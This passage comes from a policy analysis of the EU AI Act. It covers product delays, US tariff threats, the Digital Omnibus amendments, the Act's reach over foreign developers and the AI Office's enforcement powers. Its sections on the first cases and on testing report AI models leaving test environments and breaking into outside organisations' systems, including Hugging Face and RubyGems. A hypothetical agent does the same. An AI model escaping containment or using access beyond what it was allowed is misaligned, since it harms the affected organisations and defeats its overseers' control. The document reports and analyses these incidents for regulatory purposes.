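| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy: Ireland's data regulator wanted more information |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Privacy: Meta's use of Europeans' posts for training |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition: Apple cited the Digital Markets Act |
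| Versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 that can read images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU companies and residents | Disputed: Meta blamed "unpredictable" regulation |

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for the largest technology platforms. Meta's reason is less clear than Apple's. Meta announced its decision in July 2024, during a dispute with European regulators over training data, which suggests that privacy law was the reason. But the AI Act was about to enter into force, and Meta may have had both laws in mind.

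OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the EU in February 2025, almost three months after the initial launch. Users in Britain and Switzerland also had to wait, although the AI Act doesn't apply there, so the Act can't fully explain the delay.

All these delays began before the duties for general-purpose models applied, so later products are a better test of those duties. Meta refused to sign the code of practice in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code would hold back the development and release of frontier models in Europe. Meta had an interest in saying so, but it had already shown that it would withhold a model.

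In June 2026, Europe lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models for almost three weeks after the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw them. According to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026), the Commission objected to the prospect of unequal treatment. If Europe's access depends partly on American goodwill, a regulator that angers Washington risks losing that access as well as delaying a company's launch.

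The delays also show that European authorities will tolerate late products for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. If they accept a five-month wait to make Apple open its software to competitors, they might accept a similar wait for a frontier model because they generally favour regulation. The loss would be real, but foreign officials would learn less from it than if Europeans usually prioritised early access to new products.

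### Which laws Washington has threatened to punish

American officials have objected specifically to Europe's AI rules. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Two months later, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft code of practice. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Brussels had discussed adjustments to the AI Act with the Trump administration. In these exchanges, US officials criticized the rules and lobbied against them but did not state a penalty for keeping the Act.

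Tariff threats have mainly concerned other digital laws. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over digital services taxes and fines on American companies. The White House named the DMA and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates how platforms deal with illegal and harmful content. In September, Trump threatened a Section 301 trade investigation the day after the Commission fined Google $3.5 billion for breaking antitrust rules (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the president to impose tariffs and other sanctions on countries whose trade practices are found to be unfair.

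In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) made a broader threat in a post complaining of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives", quoted in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. That wording could cover the AI Act, but press reports link the threat to other disputes. Bloomberg's *US Threatens to Retaliate Against EU Firms Over Digital Tax* (2025) links it to efforts to tax American technology companies, and the Jakarta Post's *US threatens countermeasures on European service providers after EU fines* (2025) links it to fines on Google and the social media platform X. The Jakarta Post article also reports that the US government had offered lower steel tariffs in return for weaker digital rules and had ordered its diplomats to lobby against those rules.

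The USTR also listed European companies it might restrict. Fortune (2025) reported that they included Mistral, Siemens, SAP and Spotify. A dispute over platform fines could therefore harm Mistral, the EU's leading AI developer, even if US officials weren't thinking about the AI Act.

The pattern continued in 2026. In March, the USTR opened Section 301 investigations into 16 economies, including the EU, but these concerned manufacturing, according to EY's *US Trade Representative initiates Section 301 investigations into structural excess capacity* (2026). Trump later threatened a 100% tariff on countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

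In July, American lawmakers asked Trump to investigate the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Within days he announced an investigation of EU trade practices and predicted "a substantial TARIFF". The announcement came a day after the Commission fined Google €890 million under its digital competition rules (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

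A trade conflict could cost far more than compliance. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so an extra ten-point tariff on them would come to about €53 billion a year if trade stayed the same, though American importers would pay some of that. If the AI rules raised the chance of such a tariff by one percentage point, the expected cost would be about €530 million, almost 90 times the hypothetical compliance budget for Mistral.

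The DMA and DSA already create a risk of US tariffs, so only the extra risk from the AI rules counts here. If Washington would impose the tariff over Google's fines anyway, the AI Act adds nothing. Judging by the record so far, the addition seems small, although American officials could easily extend a dispute over digital rules to AI.

The EU adopted the Act in May 2024, before Trump's return to office, and legislators probably didn't foresee this much pressure. The threats are therefore weak evidence of why they passed the law, but they make keeping and enforcing it more informative. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in December 2026 the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies under the Act. American retaliation for those investigations would be much easier to attribute to the AI rules.

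### The chance to lead later

The EU is trying to avoid permanent dependence on foreign AI. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres meant to let companies train frontier models in Europe. According to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026), each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips and be about four times as powerful as the EU's largest current data centres. The Commission expects about €10 billion from public funds and hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion was committed at the time, and the chips would still come from the United States.

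Seven sites with 100,000 chips each would more than double the EU's AI computing power. They would be less impressive beside the leading American companies, since xAI already had about 200,000 chips at one site in Memphis in 2025. The EU would also need developers able to use the new capacity and customers willing to buy their products.

The model in the previous section gives a sense of how much this ambition adds to what the EU gives up by regulating. An unconcerned government with 2% of frontier capability would refuse to bind itself only if it saw more than a one-in-six chance of reaching 50%. A €30 billion plan with €1 billion committed hardly justifies an estimate that high. European leaders may be more optimistic, and even a modest chance of leading would add something to what the EU gives up.

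The Act doesn't end that chance in any case, since the EU has shown that it can amend the law in months.

The gigafactories could also complicate what foreign officials infer from the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called access to their computing power "a strategic necessity", and McNeil reports European fears that foreign suppliers could use technology as a weapon. The EU can fear catastrophe and still want its own models, but officials in Washington or Beijing will see a regulator that hopes to compete in AI itself.

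### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The closest thing to a test of Europe's resolve to regulate came in November 2023, during the final negotiations over the Act, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first, and wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead of the models.

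France had Mistral to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister, who campaigned publicly against strict rules. Like American opponents of regulation, the three governments argued that untested rules would hold back their own companies while competitors moved ahead. Their resistance suggests they thought the EU would give something up by regulating, even though Europe was far from the frontier.

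The three countries could have blocked the Act with one more ally. Blocking most laws in the Council, where national governments vote, takes at least four member states that together represent more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three had almost half.

Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December. They kept binding duties for all general-purpose models but reserved the heaviest for those above the computing threshold, which was well above anything Mistral had released. They also gave openly released models the exemptions Mistral still uses. President Macron complained a few days later that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. All member states nevertheless approved the text in February 2024.

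The compromise spared European companies most of the immediate burden, so it is less persuasive as a sacrifice. But the protection was temporary. Epoch AI estimates that two of Mistral's models later passed the threshold, and legislators could have foreseen that a successful European developer would.

The three governments' proposal would have freed OpenAI and Google from binding duties too, so it doesn't look like an attempt to hamper foreign competitors. The governments were willing to give up control over American developers to protect their own. This suggests that they placed more weight on European industry than on catastrophic risk, or at least than on the ability of these rules to reduce it. Foreign officials therefore have some reason to expect Paris to be lenient with a French company at the frontier.

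### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to the Act as part of a wider effort to reduce regulatory burdens. The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later.

Its largest change postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when the overdue technical standards were finished, with a final deadline. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which are listed in the Council's announcement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

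| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
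| AI Office powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The AI Omnibus kept the original dates for the duties on general-purpose models and for the AI Office's powers, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The National Law Review lists systemic-risk duties among those that lawmakers did not delay. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the extra four months for marking apply only to systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026.

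Other relief was permanent. Lawmakers exempted machinery from direct application of the Act, although the Commission can write similar safety requirements under the EU's machinery law. They also simplified documentation for small companies and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", according to the introduction to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Supervision of the largest AI companies became stricter. The legal news site Mondaq reports that the AI Office gained sole responsibility for certain systems built on general-purpose models and for AI within very large platforms and search engines. It can impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover while an infringement continues. According to the Council's announcement, the Office's responsibility for systems built on general-purpose models applies only when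 the same company develops both the model and the system, and areas such as policing and finance remain with national authorities.

### Did the relief favour European companies?

To some extent, the EU eased its AI rules where they affected its own industries. Machinery is an important industry in Germany and Italy, and the delay to the high-risk rules will benefit European manufacturers, banks and employers. The duties for the most capable models, which fall overwhelmingly on foreign developers, stayed in place. An observer who suspected protectionism could point to this pattern.

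But the Omnibus applies regardless of a company's nationality. American suppliers of hiring software and medical equipment received the same extra time as European ones. The delay to the marking requirement helped every company with a generative system already on sale, including OpenAI and Google. Mistral asked for a pause but received no postponement of its frontier duties.

The legislators also had practical reasons to treat the two groups of duties differently. The high-risk rules had not started to apply, and companies were still waiting for standards on how to comply. The duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year, and a code of practice already existed. The legislators could therefore have made the same distinction without considering which companies were European.

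If protectionism explains the pattern, the surviving frontier rules are poor evidence that the EU is worried about catastrophe, and foreign officials should expect the rules to last only until they start to hurt a European company.

If legislators were instead deciding which harms mattered most, the Omnibus is more reassuring. Under pressure to cut regulation, they postponed protections against everyday harms but left those against large-scale risks alone. Relaxing the frontier duties would have pleased both Mistral and Washington, so a government that cared only about industry and trade had good reason to do it. The EU's choice not to is perhaps the best evidence in the Omnibus that it takes large-scale risks seriously.

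That evidence is still modest, because keeping the duties cost European companies little and Washington had directed its main threats at other laws. Rangone is also concerned that the original proposal would weaken trust in the whole framework by changing central provisions months before they applied. A foreign official might reasonably wonder whether the frontier duties would survive a similar campaign if more European companies had to meet them.

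If the AI Office made the French developer Mistral delay an important model because of a catastrophic risk, France would lose part of its investment in technological independence, and the EU would fall further behind in AI while spending billions to catch up. Foreign officials would have more reason to believe that Europe is concerned about such risks after that decision than after a much larger penalty for OpenAI.

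## How does EU law bind developers based elsewhere, and where does its reach stop?

American companies train most frontier models in the United States, where the EU has no authority over them. The EU can regulate what these companies offer in Europe, and European legislators used that authority to apply the AI Act to foreign developers. A company must meet the Act's duties for any model it offers to European users, but it can mostly ignore those duties if it stays out of Europe.

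It is less clear how much of a developer's work the duties cover. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered other organisations' systems. The Commission believes the Act covers a model from the start of its main training run, but some lawyers argue that testing before release is exempt.

### Who counts as a provider

Article 2 defines the Act's scope. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, applies the duties for general-purpose models to any company that places such a model on the EU market. The Act calls such a company a provider.

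Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even if users pay nothing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples such as putting the model in a chatbot, uploading it to a public site for download, or selling access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

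A developer can't avoid the Act simply by selling through an intermediary. Suppose an American developer supplies a model only to an American software company, which builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in Germany. The Commission would treat the model as being on the EU market and the developer as its provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out the model's distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other companies' products, the software company becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

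A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few European companies could afford that for a frontier model, so responsibility for an American model will normally stay with its original developer.

The Act reaches further for AI systems, meaning finished products such as hiring software. It covers a foreign company whose system never enters the EU if people use the system's output there. An American recruitment agency that uses AI to rank job applicants for a Belgian employer could be covered. The duties for general-purpose models have no such extension, so the EU claims broader authority over foreign companies for everyday harms than for catastrophic ones.

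A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing a model there. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the rules, it has to resign and tell the AI Office why. The representative gives officials a contact in Europe, but the Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence don't need a representative unless the model has systemic risk.

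### Which models have systemic risk

A provider can challenge the presumption created by the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but it has to show that its model doesn't match the most advanced models of the day. It must meet all the duties while the Commission considers the argument. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, because in the Commission's view a model still has the risks that its safeguards are meant to reduce.

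By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. Yet the model performed about as well as leading American models on many tests.

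Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a larger one, could also keep some capable models below the threshold, because the guidelines don't require developers to count the computing power that went into the larger model. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can also change the threshold without passing a new law. Both steps require officials to notice that a foreign model has become dangerous, which is harder than checking how much computing power was used to train it.

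### One American developer, from training to release

Harbor, a hypothetical company in California, has never sold anything in Europe. It plans a model that will use 300 billion parameters at a time and learn from 30 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than five times the threshold. Harbor intends to offer the model to European customers in October 2027.

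| 2027 | What Harbor does | Duties on the Commission's reading | Duties if the Act starts at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Settles its training plan | Notify the Commission by 25 January | None |
| 1 March | Starts the main training run | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; protect the model from theft | None |
| July | Tests an agent, which enters another company's systems | Report the incident if it is serious; reassess the risks | None under the AI Act |
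| September | Prepares its European launch | Appoint a representative; complete the documentation | The same |
| 1 October | Opens its API to EU customers | Publish the training-data summary; continue the earlier duties | All duties for the model apply |
| December | Releases an improved version | Update the documentation and the risk assessment | The same |

The January notice comes so early because Harbor can calculate the total computing power before training begins. The Commission expects companies to make that estimate in advance, to within 30%, and to report it to two significant figures. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep monitoring its use in case the total rises.

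The Commission defines "the start of training" as the start of the large run that gives a model its general abilities, not the smaller experiments before it. It treats anything Harbor later develops from that run as the same model, so Harbor's existing duties also apply to the December version, even if Harbor changes the product's name.

If Harbor signs the code of practice, it also has to give the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time of release, with limited exceptions, and report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. The Commission warns that it may send such companies more requests for information and access to their models, because it will know less about what they are doing.

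For models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This exception matters less as newer models replace the older ones.

### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can start by demanding documents and information. Refusing such a demand is itself grounds for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

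If the information isn't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientists. Under *Article 92*, as published online by the European Commission, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before asking for access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

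For those evaluations, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's source code and its weights, which are the numbers that store what it has learned. They can ask for as much access as the company gives its own employees, and sometimes more. They can also make the company switch off logging so it can't see which tests they run. An American developer would have to let a foreign government examine some of its most valuable secrets, although the experts involved have to keep them confidential.

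The Commission can then require a provider to meet its documentation duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, under the provision reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024). It can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about large-scale harm in the EU. A regulator that can't carry out good evaluations will therefore find it harder to use this power.

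The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds preliminary evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. If Harbor had turnover of €20 billion, including €3 billion from the EU, its maximum fine would be €600 million, or a fifth of its annual EU sales. If the 3% applied only to those sales, the maximum would be €90 million. Harbor could avoid future fines by leaving the EU market, but it would lose its sales there.

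Before the Commission fines a company, it must set out its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can see the evidence against it, though only outside lawyers and experts may view some documents, and it can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission can also open proceedings and then close the case without a fine.

### The first cases

The first serious test of the EU's powers came almost as soon as it had them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in a cybersecurity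 test.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, to more than 30 providers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the AI Office's scientists in a speech that these had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. One security question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

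In October the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient (Constantin, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, Euronews, 2026). Officials asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

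On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's article of 6 December. The Commission had not announced any proceedings by that date.

OpenAI may also have failed to report an earlier incident. Soares writes that Brussels acknowledged the company had not reported one in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The guidelines count major cyberattacks among the serious incidents that providers must report. If the Commission believes OpenAI should have reported the May incident, it is already applying the reporting duty to an incident that occurred during testing.

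The Commission could find it difficult to punish OpenAI for the two incidents. The duties already applied when they happened, but the Commission's power to impose fines began only on 2 August 2026. Under the guidelines, it will fine providers that were still not complying on that date. It would therefore have a stronger case if it could show a failure that continued past that date, such as a report that OpenAI still hadn't filed or a risk assessment it hadn't corrected.

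### Does the Act apply before release?

The companies have a stronger argument in Article 2, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A separate exclusion covers models built and used only for scientific research, but a company that planned to sell its model would find this harder to claim.

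The structure of the Act supports the same conclusion. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it to Soares as "product legislation", a kind of law built around the moment when a product goes on sale or into use. A toaster manufacturer can burn out prototypes in its own laboratory without involving product law, which applies once it ships a toaster to a shop. Several of the AI Office's powers fit this pattern. For example, it can recall a model only after someone has received it.

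The Commission would face another difficulty if Harbor had planned to sell only in the United States and decided in September to enter Europe. Harbor would then have become a provider long after its training run began, and it is hard to see how it could have broken a provider's duties in March. European courts also expect the law to be clear before a company is penalized for breaking it.

The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act's text gives this view some support. The duty to notify begins when a company knows that its model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The recitals, which introduce the Act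 and explain its purpose, refer to the model's "entire lifecycle". Recitals can help a court interpret the articles but can't override them.

The Commission's view also has a practical basis, since thieves can steal a model before its release and an agent can attack other computers while its developer is still testing it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyber offence among the large-scale harms that providers must address. If the duties started only at release, a company could ignore the risks of theft and attack for months beforehand without breaking the Act.

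A court could reconcile the two sets of provisions by treating the tests as exempt but requiring the company to account for them at release. Harbor would then break no rule in July when its agent entered another company's systems, but by October it would have to show that it had investigated the incident and dealt with the risk. This reading would give the duty on development risks some effect without ignoring the exclusion. But if Harbor never released the model in Europe, the Commission could do nothing about the July incident.

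The sources in Bloomberg's report suggested that the Commission might go further. According to Stanciuc, they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would come closer to regulating the research itself, and legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act reaches that far.

The dispute may matter less if the models involved were already on sale, because the exclusion covers only activities before a model goes on the market. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) identifies one of the models in the Hugging Face incident as OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was available in the EU at the time, OpenAI could hardly argue that its duties for Sol had not begun. Even a new version still in testing might not be exempt, since the Commission treats everything a company develops from one large training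 run as a single model. A judge who rejected that broad definition could find the new version exempt.

The exclusion in Article 2 does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, meant to gather data and check compliance. An agent's unplanned escape into a real company's systems fits that definition poorly. Article 2 also requires companies to follow other EU laws while they test, so data protection law may still apply even if the AI Act does not.

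The dispute affects how much the EU can promise. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause in frontier development so that safety research could catch up. When journalists asked about this, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. For an American model still in testing, that is true only if the courts accept something close to the Commission's reading.

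### Staff and technical capacity

When the powers took effect, the unit responsible for using them had 36 staff, according to Stan. That is about one person for each company that received the first requests for information, and each company could have several models. The AI Office as a whole had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission, but many of them work on other matters, such as promoting the use of AI in European industry.

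Outside scientists supply some of the expertise the Office lacks. The Commission has appointed a panel of 60 independent experts and made Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, the Office's lead scientific adviser. In 2025 it also advertised contracts worth about €9 million for help testing models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These arrangements can give the Office access to specialists it couldn't easily hire, because AI companies pay them far more than the Commission does.

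They may also create conflicts of interest. When the Commission chooses an evaluator, it has to consider whether the evaluator has had a contract with the developer in the past 12 months. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models gained their experience by working for the companies that build them.

The Office relies heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups warned that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The signatories, who included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted the EU to develop ways to verify claims about computing power and test results. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has enough legal power but needs more resources, technical expertise and political backing.

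Whistleblowers could reveal some of what companies leave out. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with providers, including providers outside Europe. It has another for businesses that build products on general-purpose models and suspect a provider of breaking the rules. These channels can't replace the ability to test a model directly, but a good tip can help a small team decide what to investigate.

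The AI Office could have some effect by using its powers selectively. A single well-prepared case against OpenAI might make other companies more careful, and reading an incident report takes few staff. Routinely inspecting every frontier model would be much harder. The models change every few months, and developers have more staff and computing power to prepare for inspections than the Office has to conduct them.

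### What remains out of reach

Even if the courts accepted the Commission's entire argument, the AI Office couldn't order Harbor to stop training a model in California, or selling it in the United States, if Harbor never intended to offer it in Europe. The Office's strongest measures concern the European market, so they work only on companies that value it. Whether developers change their conduct everywhere to keep European customers is a separate question.

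A company can also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Harbor's unreleased model would probably qualify if it ran part of the service that European customers use, but probably not if it only helped Harbor's researchers design the next model. Yet a model that speeds up AI research could be among the most important in a race between states.

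Article 2 of the Act also excludes AI systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU member states insisted on this exclusion to keep control of their national security, not as a concession to Washington or Beijing. The Act therefore does not cover the uses of AI that rival governments have most reason to fear from each other.

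The Act is harder to enforce against developers that only publish their models than against American companies with large European businesses. A Chinese developer that uploads a model for anyone to download places it on the EU market, and if the model has systemic risk, the developer has the same duties as OpenAI. But a recall can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. If the developer also has no office, money or paying customers in Europe, the Commission may struggle to collect a fine.

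Withdrawal is a limited remedy even for companies that sell in Europe. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could claim to have fixed the problem, or shut down one model and replaced it with another. Pandit thought regulators should ask what would prevent the next incident. Regulators could check whether companies were keeping the promises they made when they signed the code of practice, or require them to cut off a model's internet access until they had solved a safety problem.

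### How South Korea reaches foreign companies

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general AI law that took effect on 22 January 2026, also covers foreign companies. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Because it depends on an act's effects, this test is broader than the EU's test for general-purpose models, which depends on when a company first offers a model. If an agent escaped from a test in California and harmed Korean users, a lawyer could argue that the law applied. It would be harder to show that the company had broken a specific duty, since most duties fall on businesses that provide AI products or services.

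The Korean law has its own category for the most capable systems. It starts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold, so Harbor's model would fall below it. Companies with systems above that threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and prepare to respond to accidents. Large foreign companies with no Korean office, such as those with at least a million daily users in Korea, must appoint a local representative, much as the EU requires.

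Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Harbor's maximum fine in the EU would be tens of thousands of times larger. The Korean government also promised companies a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The science ministry can order a company to correct or stop a violation, so its influence over a developer such as OpenAI depends mainly on those orders and on how much the company wants to keep its Korean customers.

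## Do foreign developers change their conduct worldwide because of EU rules?

A model trained in California could cause a catastrophe in Europe even if its developer never sold it there. A law that changed only what Europeans can buy would therefore do little to protect them. The AI Act makes more sense as a response to fear of such a catastrophe if it leads American and Chinese developers to make their models safer everywhere.

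EU rules have spread beyond Europe before. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. The effect is de facto when companies apply an EU rule worldwide because that is simpler than running a separate European business, and de jure when other governments copy the rule into their own laws. The political scientist Ben Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, calls the EU's data protection regulation the most celebrated digital example. Companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide, and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

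For frontier AI, the de facto effect matters more. If Brazil copied the AI Act, American developers would have to comply in one more market, but only American authorities can order them to change what they do at home.

### Bradford's conditions

Bradford expects companies to follow EU rules worldwide when five conditions hold. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and stricter standards than other places. The rules must apply to an "inelastic" target, meaning one that can't easily move out of the EU's reach. Companies must also find it hard to separate their European business from the rest, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, 2022) applied these conditions to the AI Act while it was still a proposal.

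The European market is large enough for frontier developers to want to keep it, although its exact value to them is uncertain. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's IPO filing. The company had revenue of $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026). About a third of the 2025 revenue came from outside the United States (Eastmoney, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*, 2026). That is about $1.5 billion, which includes revenue from Asia and other regions as well as Europe. If half of it came from the EU, the EU provided about $760 million, or a sixth of the company's revenue. The same share of revenue in the first half of 2026 would be $2.7 billion.

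The best public figure for OpenAI is a user count that the Digital Services Act requires it to report. The company reported that about 120 million people in the EU used ChatGPT's search feature in an average month between April and September 2025. Many of them probably paid nothing, so the figure is a better measure of ChatGPT's popularity in Europe than of OpenAI's revenue there.

A developer that earns about a sixth of its revenue in Europe has good reason to pay for the documentation and testing needed to stay in that market. It would be much more hesitant to accept a rule that reduced its sales elsewhere, where it earns the other five-sixths.

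The EU's capacity to enforce the Act doesn't match the size of its market, because the AI Office has so few people to inspect frontier models. But in 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung counted high regulatory capacity among the EU's strengths. They also thought customers outside the EU might see EU compliance as a sign that a product was trustworthy, which would give companies a reason to comply even where nobody enforced the rules.

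An EU rule changes a company's conduct only where it requires more than the company already does or other laws require. The US federal government requires little. In September 2026 President Trump chose a pact that relies on the companies to supervise themselves (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026). California's 2025 law on frontier AI goes further, requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU is still stricter, because the AI Office can test a model itself and restrict its sale, and its fines can be hundreds of times larger.

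Rules on sales have an inelastic target, because a developer can move its data centres or researchers to another country but can't move its European customers. Those customers could switch products, though. A German company that disliked the price or the limits of a compliant American model could download a Chinese one. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that if many customers did this, developers would have less reason to stay in the European market and more reason to sell a non-compliant version elsewhere.

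### Which practices can a company confine to Europe?

Non-divisibility is the condition that varies most from one duty to another. Let *D* be what it costs a company to keep a separate version of its product or practice for Europe. Let *N* be what it loses by applying the European rule to everyone else. A company that has decided to stay in Europe complies worldwide when

*N* < *D*.

Harbor, the imaginary Californian developer from the previous section, earns €17 billion of its €20 billion turnover outside the EU. Suppose it removes detailed material on pathogens from its training data to meet its duties under the Act. The model becomes slightly less useful to biologists, and Harbor loses €50 million of sales outside the EU. Training a second, unfiltered model to avoid that loss would cost perhaps €500 million, so Harbor sells the filtered model everywhere.

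Now suppose finishing the risk report for the AI Office delays the launch by a month. Waiting a month everywhere would put off about €1.4 billion of sales outside Europe. If Harbor permanently lost even a tenth of those sales, the delay would cost it €140 million. Launching in the United States first and blocking European customers for a month would cost almost nothing, so Harbor would delay the launch only in Europe.

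| Practice | Can a company confine it to Europe? | Reason |
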